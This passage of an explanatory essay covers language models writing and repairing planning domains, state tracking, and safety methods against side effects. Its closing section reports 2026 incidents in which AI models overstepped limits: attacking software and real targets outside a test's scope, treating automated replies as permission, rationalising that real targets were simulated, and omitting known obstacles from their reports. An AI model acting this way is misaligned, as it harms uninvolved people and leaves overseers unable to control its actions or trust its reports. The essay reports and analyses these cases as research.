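Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAR*, measured the gap between finding a plan and describing the world correctly. They had GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-Chat write 30 domains for drones, with tasks such as deliveries and watering plants. The models wrote one action at a time, each from a description that could be incomplete. Each prompt included a similar action from another domain and instructions to work out the objects, then the preconditions, then the effects. A program checked the syntax, and the researchers corrected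 by hand any errors the model couldn't fix.

With the best version of the method, a planner solved 95.19 per cent of 270 problems in the generated domains. Huang and colleagues stress that this shows only that the actions lead from the start to the goal on paper. They therefore made two further comparisons with a reference version of each domain:

- They ran the plans from the generated domain in the reference domain, where a plan fails if the language model has left out a precondition it needed.
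- They ran the reference plans in the generated domain, where a plan fails if the language model has invented a precondition that it doesn't meet.

Wrong effects can make a domain too permissive or too strict. The generated plans failed more often than the reference plans, so the language models seem to have made the drones' world too permissive more often than too strict. Step-by-step reasoning alone made GPT-4.1-mini's domains about 16 per cent more likely to yield a plan, but slightly lowered both measures of fidelity. Tuning a system to produce solvable domains could therefore make those domains less faithful.

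Even these comparisons wouldn't catch the last mistake in the table, because the plan delivers the parcel in both versions of the domain. The missing effect concerns only where the vase is, which hardly matters for a single delivery but does matter once a user adds a constraint about the vase or uses the same domain for another goal. Laule and colleagues say they don't claim that their generated domains are equivalent to the originals.

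### Repairing a flawed domain

Language models can also correct a domain that someone else wrote. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, used 12 competition domains in which other researchers had randomly added or removed preconditions and effects. Each domain comes with test plans, some that must work and some that must fail at a particular step.

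A conventional repair program looks for the smallest set of changes that passes all the tests, and ignores what the names mean. Suppose lift-parcel has lost its effect, so the plan lift-parcel, open-door, carry-parcel-to-office fails at the last step. Any of these changes makes the plan work again:

- Lifting the parcel makes the robot hold it.
- Opening the door makes the robot hold the parcel.
- Carrying the parcel doesn't require the robot to hold it.

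All three are equally small, so the program may choose any of them unless another test rules it out. A language model can recognise the right one from the names.

The researchers compared each set of repairs with the original domain using F₁, which combines the share of proposed changes that are correct with the share of correct changes that were proposed. A perfect repair scores 1. The conventional program averaged 0.49. GLM 5.2, which saw only the flawed domain, averaged 0.87. At default settings, the best model from 2025 scored 0.53 and the best from 2026 scored 0.85.

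However, GLM 5.2's repairs passed only 82 per cent of the tests on average, and only 6 per cent in a domain called Thoughtful. The conventional program passes all tests by design. When the language models could also read the test plans, the best average rose to 92 per cent. DeepSeek V4 Pro achieved this, but its result for Thoughtful was again 6 per cent.

The program passed every test but often restored the wrong domain, while the language model that came closest to the right one often failed tests. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher propose a system, not yet built, in which a language model ranks the plausible repairs and a conventional program makes sure that the tests pass. They also warn that the domains are public, so the models may have seen the correct versions in training.

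### Predicting effects without PDDL

A language model can also predict what actions do without writing PDDL. In *ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025), the model first extracts the initial state, the actions and the question from a text. It then works through the actions one at a time, checking whether each is possible in the current state and writing out the complete next state. Finally, it answers the question from the last state. People still have to describe each action's preconditions and effects, but they can do so in English.

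Wu and Liu tested this with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, all from 2024. In one domain, DeepSeek-V3's score on questions about effects rose from 52 per cent with an ordinary prompt to 100 per cent. In another, GPT-4o's score on questions about the whole state fell from 80 to 53 per cent, perhaps because the initial state contained a long list of connections between places. GPT-4o-mini often did worse than it had with ordinary prompts.

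When they read through the wrong answers, Wu and Liu found errors that they connect with the three classical problems:

- **Frame problem:** facts about objects that the action doesn't involve change anyway, or facts that should change stay the same.
- **Ramification problem:** the model misses an indirect effect. It moves a block from a stack to the table, for example, but doesn't notice that the block underneath is now clear.
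- **Qualification problem:** the model adds a precondition of its own and declares a possible action impossible. GPT-4o-mini was especially prone to this.

They don't say how common each type was, and the types only loosely match the classical problems. In the usual PDDL version of the blocks world, the author lists the lower block's becoming clear as a direct effect rather than a ramification. The qualification problem is mainly about obstacles that an author leaves out, whereas these models add ones that don't exist. The frame errors are the most informative, because a STRIPS program with correct lists can't make them. It leaves unlisted facts untouched in memory, while a language model that writes out the whole state again after each action can get any fact wrong.

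The highest and lowest scores above come from ActionReasoningBench, which Handa and colleagues published in 2025 to test reasoning with and without ramification constraints. Wu and Liu give no separate scores for questions with such constraints, so their results don't show how well the models handle indirect effects in general. They also found wrong answers in the benchmark's answer key and corrected those they noticed, but couldn't check every question.

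### Whether a model keeps a record of the world

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for something like a stored state inside language models. Their texts describe seven boxes and a series of steps that put in, remove or move objects, then end with a question about the contents of one box. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers meant to read a fact from a model's internal activity.

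In CodeLlama-13B, probes predicted with almost 90 per cent accuracy whether an object mentioned in the text was in the box being asked about. Probes for which box each object was in were less than 30 per cent accurate, compared with about 12 per cent for guessing. The model therefore seems to collect the relevant information at the end, once the box is specified, rather than update a record of all the boxes as it processes the text.

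To handle a removal, the model marks the object as removed, but not from which box. This works as long as there is only one object of each kind and nobody puts it back. The researchers therefore tested the models on texts where this method should fail. In one test, the hat is in box 3 and the instruction is to remove the hat from box 0. The contents of box 3 should stay the same, but CodeLlama-13B left the hat out of its answer in 84 per cent of cases, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B in 49 per cent. Erasing the mark inside the model restored the hat to the answer in 66 per cent of CodeLlama-13B's failures and 59 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, which supports the explanation. When someone removed an object and later put it in another box, CodeLlama-13B omitted it in 62 per cent of cases, but Llama-3.1-70B in only 1 per cent.

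These models had to answer immediately. Writing out intermediate steps lets a model record the state after each change. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, asked models for the order of three people in a line after up to ten swaps. After ten swaps, Llama 3 70B was right 52 per cent of the time without written reasoning, which is no better than guessing, and 84 per cent with it. GPT-4o was almost always right either way. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how often current models make such mistakes.

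### Language models against planners

More recent models plan far better, at least when they receive a complete description. In the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 tasks, compared with 234 for the best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu. It still solved 231 when the names were replaced with random ones. GPT-3.5 solved none of the original tasks and GPT-4.1 only 20. The tasks were also much larger than those in earlier tests of language models, with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps.

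Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu was uneven. It solved 44 of 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children, compared with Scorpion Maidu's 23, but only 16 of 45 about planetary rovers, compared with Scorpion Maidu's 31. Familiarity with the domains doesn't explain Gemini's results with random names. With those names, it solved seven fewer tasks in the four domains it never recognised, down from 141 to 134, and also seven fewer in the other four.

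The planners ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically solved tasks within seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1, another model in the comparison, needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. A language model also can't guarantee that its plan is correct.

The comparison tests the ability to find a solution, which McCarthy and Hayes called the heuristic part of intelligence. Gemini never had to work out what an action changes, what it leaves alone or what might prevent it, because the prompt for each of the 360 tasks included the full domain and task files, and the eight domain files already specified all of this.

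## From planning goals to objectives for AI systems

The 360 competition tasks came with complete goals and complete domains, but few requests outside a competition do. Someone who trains an agent with rewards, or who tells a language model in English to fetch a parcel, mentions a few things and leaves out everything else. Several writers on AI safety have compared this omission to the frame problem.

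### A footnote and two stronger claims

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine an agent rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the agent will probably knock it over. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for knocking it over, but there may be many other things the agent could disrupt, such as an electrical socket or the walls. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" to all the others. They add in a footnote that this seems intuitively related to the frame problem, but they don't develop the idea.

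Later authors draw the link more firmly. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, call avoiding side effects a version of the frame problem, because each action can have many effects and a designer can't penalise all the bad ones. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the classic frame problem in natural-language instructions, where users often don't say which parts of the environment an agent should leave unchanged.

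### What an optimiser does with missing variables

An omission can do more harm in an objective than in a planning goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that if a system optimises a function of *n* variables and the objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the rest to extreme values. People may care a great deal about one of these variables.

Suppose a robot takes 60 seconds to make a delivery if it brushes past a vase, and each centimetre of clearance adds 0.01 seconds. With no clearance, the robot has a 50 per cent chance of breaking the vase, and this chance falls by one percentage point per centimetre until it reaches zero. The owner considers a broken vase as bad as a 100-second delay.

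| Clearance | Delivery time | Chance of breakage | Time plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 60.00 s | 50% | 110.00 s |
| 25 cm | 60.25 s | 25% | 85.25 s |
| 50 cm | 60.50 s | 0% | 60.50 s |
| 100 cm | 61.00 s | 0% | 61.00 s |

If the objective contains only the delivery time, the best clearance is zero. The robot saves half a second but causes an expected loss of 50. Zero clearance would still be the fastest choice if each centimetre added only a millionth of a second.

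As Russell's "often" implies, an optimizer doesn't always choose an extreme value. If clearance had no effect on the time, the objective would leave the clearance open, just as a STRIPS goal leaves open the fluents it doesn't mention, and the robot might pass the vase at any distance. A planner that accepts the first plan it finds is also less likely to choose an extreme value than one that looks for the best plan.

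### Where the comparison works and where it breaks down

Neither an action description nor an objective can list every fact about the world, so both need a rule for the facts they omit. For actions, the rule is that omitted facts stay the same. For objectives, the usual rule is that omitted facts don't matter. The safety proposals would replace it with a rule closer to the one for actions, under which the system should leave omitted facts unchanged.

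Persistence is a claim about the world, so anyone who doubts that opening the door leaves the lamp off can open the door and check. "Leave the rest alone" is a guess about what people want. The robot can't learn whether the owner minds finding the vase in the office by looking at the vase, and a better description of vases and parcels doesn't improve the guess.

In the parcel world's original table of actions, the robot moves the vase without predicting it, and a more accurate model would correct that. In the version with the conditional effect, the planner predicts the move exactly and goes ahead, because the goal doesn't mention the vase. Saisubramanian and colleagues trace side effects to incomplete models, and *Semantic Vector Spaces for Broadening Consideration of Consequences* (2018) also attributes them to an insufficient model of causal chains. An incomplete model explains the first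 case but not the second. Amodei and colleagues count side effects among the results of a wrong objective, which can do harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

A perfect model would include the owner and predict her complaint, but the planner would still need an instruction to avoid that predicted outcome. An instruction to avoid complaints has gaps of its own, since the robot could also avoid them by hiding the damage.

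There is still some reason for an agent to leave things alone. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be negative on average, because they disrupt a status quo that may reflect human preferences. This assumption is more plausible for a furnished office than for a building site. They concede that an agent has no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

### Penalising lost options

Don't-disturb constraints require a list of what to protect, and the symbolic methods for minimising side effects count changed fluents. Researchers in reinforcement learning wanted a penalty that needs neither such a list nor fluents. They first had to choose what to compare the present state with. The initial state is a poor choice when other people also act, so most approaches compare the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, according to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017).

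Doing nothing is hard to define for an AI system. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot carrying a heavy box is not being passive if it suddenly stops. The definition also depends on how the state is described, since a spinning fan can count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* in 2018. It measures how much harder the agent has made it to reach other states. If *s* is the actual state and *s*′ is the state that doing nothing would have produced, the penalty is

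*d*(*s*, *s*′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(*s*′, *x*) − R(*s*, *x*), 0)

The sum runs over all states *x*, and |S| is the number of states. In a deterministic world, R(*s*, *x*) is γᴺ, where N is the smallest number of steps from *s* to *x* and γ is a discount slightly below 1. If *x* cannot be reached from *s*, R is zero. The agent's reward for the task falls by *d* times a weight that the designer chooses.

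In this example, a vase can be on the parcel, off it or broken, and γ = 0.9. The robot can move the vase off the parcel, put it back or break it, each in one step. If the robot does nothing, the vase stays on the parcel.

| State of the vase | R to "on parcel" | R to "set aside" | R to "broken" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on the parcel | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| set aside | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.03 |
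| broken | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.63 |

The penalty for breaking the vase is 19 times the penalty for setting it aside, although nobody specified that breakage is bad. If each action changed one fluent, a penalty based on the number of changed fluents would be the same for both. But the first penalty depends on what the robot can do. In the original parcel world, no action puts the vase back, so the penalty for setting it aside would be 0.33, about half the penalty for breaking it.

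Turner and colleagues report that penalising lost reachability gave results similar to their own method's in small grid worlds. Their main objection is that the penalty scales badly, because a straightforward calculation has to consider every pair of states. The parcel world's 128 states form 16,384 pairs, and a billion states would form a billion billion.

### Preserving the ability to do other things

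Turner and colleagues use *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which replaces the states with a small set of extra reward functions. These needn't have anything to do with the task. The agent's reward for doing action *a* in state *s* becomes

R_AUP(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) − (λ/*m*) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

Here R is the reward for the task, *m* is the number of extra reward functions and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect from the *i*th extra function after doing *a*, with later rewards discounted. The formula therefore penalizes any action that changes how well the agent could pursue the extra goals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

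They tested this in SafeLife, a game in which coloured cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for creating grey cells or removing red ones. The reward does not depend on green patterns, which stand for things people would like to keep. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with how they would have developed without the agent.

The researchers used a single extra reward function, the output of a network that had learned to compress the agent's view into one number. The table compares an AUP agent with one that had no penalty. The last column describes an agent with the naive penalty for distance from the initial state.

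| Task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP | Naive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy version | higher | 28% | few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% | fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | lower | 63% | fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 111% | 39% | usually no reward at all |

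The naive penalty limited side effects well in the three tasks where, as classical planning assumes, nothing changes by itself. It failed when yellow cells began to appear. Amodei and colleagues had predicted this failure for an agent that tries to keep everything as it was.

Turner and colleagues hadn't expected one arbitrary reward function to be enough. They suspect that destroying a pattern makes many different goals harder at once, so almost any of them can serve as a warning. The penalty's weight, λ, needs to be set carefully, because the agent stopped moving when they raised it far enough. The penalty also doesn't prevent serious mistakes while the agent is still learning.

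A deeper objection is that AUP preserves what the agent can still do, regardless of what people want. It penalizes easily reversible actions very little, so a robot that can carry the vase back at any time has little reason not to leave it in the office, even if the owner will search the store for it. Conversely, the owner may have asked for an irreversible change, as when a cook breaks eggs. Relative reachability has the same weakness.

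General measures of influence can fail in other ways. Amodei and colleagues consider penalising *empowerment*, which measures how precisely an agent can control its future. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts for at most one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not. An agent penalised for empowerment might even destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

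### What the state of a room reveals

In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues suggested looking for the missing preferences in the environment, because people have usually been acting in it before the robot arrives. As Turner and colleagues summarise the idea, if a room has vases in it, people must have gone out of their way to avoid them, so the robot should too.

The method works backwards from the first state the robot sees, *s*₀, to the preferences θ that could have led to it:

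P(θ | *s*₀) ∝ P(*s*₀ | θ) × P(θ)

The program calculates P(*s*₀ | θ) from what someone with preferences θ would probably have done before the robot came and how likely those actions were to leave the room in this state.

Suppose the owner has walked past the vase ten times. An owner who doesn't care about the vase has a 30 per cent chance of breaking it on each walk, and one who does care has a 1 per cent chance. The vase survives all ten walks with probability 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03 if the owner doesn't care and 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 if the owner does. If the robot initially assigns equal probability to the two cases, finding the vase intact raises the probability that the owner cares to 97 per cent. After only one walk, it would be 59 per cent.

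A robot can therefore infer something about people's preferences from observation, but only with assumptions about how they behave and how long they have been acting in the environment. It also has to know what persists without care. A concrete pillar would be standing whether or not anyone valued it, so the robot can't infer a preference from it. Nor can it infer one from a vase that arrived this morning, since nobody has had much time to break it. If an owner never found time to mend a lamp, the robot may wrongly infer that the owner wants it broken.

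### Do language models already know the exceptions?

Language models are trained on text about things like vases, owners and apologies, so perhaps people no longer need to list the exceptions. *Semantic Vector Spaces for Broadening Consideration of Consequences* made a version of this argument before such models were common. It treats AI safety as part of the general problem of automating understanding, and predicts that progress on real-world tasks will bring progress in carrying them out without undesirable side effects.

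In 2024, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* reported that agents filled gaps in their instructions with unwarranted assumptions and so took risky actions. It suggests that agents could ask clarifying questions or act conservatively, but says it is unclear how well this would work in new situations. In 2025, Wu and Liu found that models sometimes failed to apply preconditions and effects stated outright in the description, so including a fact in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will use it.

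In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested whether models can recover goal conditions that a user left out. They generated 500 planning tasks in five competition domains and removed between one and five conditions from each goal. The models received the remaining goal and the plan that the user, who had false beliefs about the initial state, expected the robot to follow. The models then had to name every condition the user wanted.

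No model asked a question unprompted. In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to ask questions, and another language model with access to the full goal answered as the user. The table gives the share of tasks in which a model named all the hidden conditions and added no others.

| Domain | Gemma-4-26B, without and with questions | Qwen3.5-27B, without and with questions |
|---|---|---|
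| Blocks world | 18%, 55% | 27%, 35% |
| Sandwiches | 24%, 32% | 25%, 22% |
| Deliveries by truck | 32%, 42% | 45%, 45% |
| Planetary rovers | 29%, 39% | 56%, 52% |
| Satellites | 8%, 9% | 15%, 16% |

Asking questions helped Gemma far more in the blocks world than in any other domain, and made little difference to Qwen. Both models also invented extra goals more often after asking, partly because the simulated user sometimes gave false answers. At other times the simulated user listed the goal, which left nothing to infer.

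These results don't settle the claim about common sense. The researchers chose the missing conditions at random, so a model couldn't infer from knowledge of the world that someone wants block 5 on block 1. They also asked directly for the goals in the first prompt, so the models had little reason to reply with a question. Both models are mid-sized, and frontier models may do better.

OpenAI's newer models seem to ask more readily. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that, according to OpenAI's guide, this model may propose a next step and wait when a user's intent is unclear. For long tasks, the guide recommends stating the desired outcome and which decisions need the user's input. Its sample prompts tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, but to check before doing anything irreversible or destructive. These instructions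 set a default for whatever the rest of the prompt doesn't mention, and like relative reachability, the default depends on whether a change can be undone. The developer still has to write it down.

### Knowing a limit without keeping to it

A model may violate an unstated limit because it fails to infer the limit, or because it infers the limit and violates it anyway. Better common sense would help only in the first case.

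In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside the scope of simulated security tests more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

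Some of these attacks may have resulted from misunderstandings. Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Help Net Security reports that AISI then tightened the instructions and limited the test to a list of local components. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on targets that weren't on the list, which a missing instruction can't explain.

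AISI ran the tests with Astra's cyber classifiers switched off, and the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. In OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. AISI's tests ranked the two models the other way, but the findings needn't conflict, since AISI looked at one kind of attack and OpenAI's statement covers restrictions overall.

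An incident in July 2026 shows the gap between knowledge and behaviour more clearly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of an AISI test with internet access. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people.

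Mythos 5 also often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. So it could state the limit correctly and still justify not applying it. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 stood out. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic restarted the model from one point in the original record, it began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

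OpenAI met the same difficulty in a product. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model, which the company shelved in late September, tended in internal tests to act beyond its authorised scope without checking back. It had also become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping short. An agent working on a task can treat a limit as another obstacle, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* cites Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, on how hard it is to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles.

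Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performs similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but is more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work.

Classical planners don't have this second problem. A correctly programmed planner discards every plan that violates a don't-disturb constraint, so stating the constraint is enough to enforce it within the planner's model of the world. An instruction to a language model makes some actions less likely without ruling any out. A program outside the language model can restore a hard limit. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. This removed the need to list websites the agents should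 leave alone, but it also removed every legitimate use of the internet. If a barrier is to let useful connections through, someone has to specify which connections are useful. AISI expects that such barriers could also become less reliable as models get better at escaping them.
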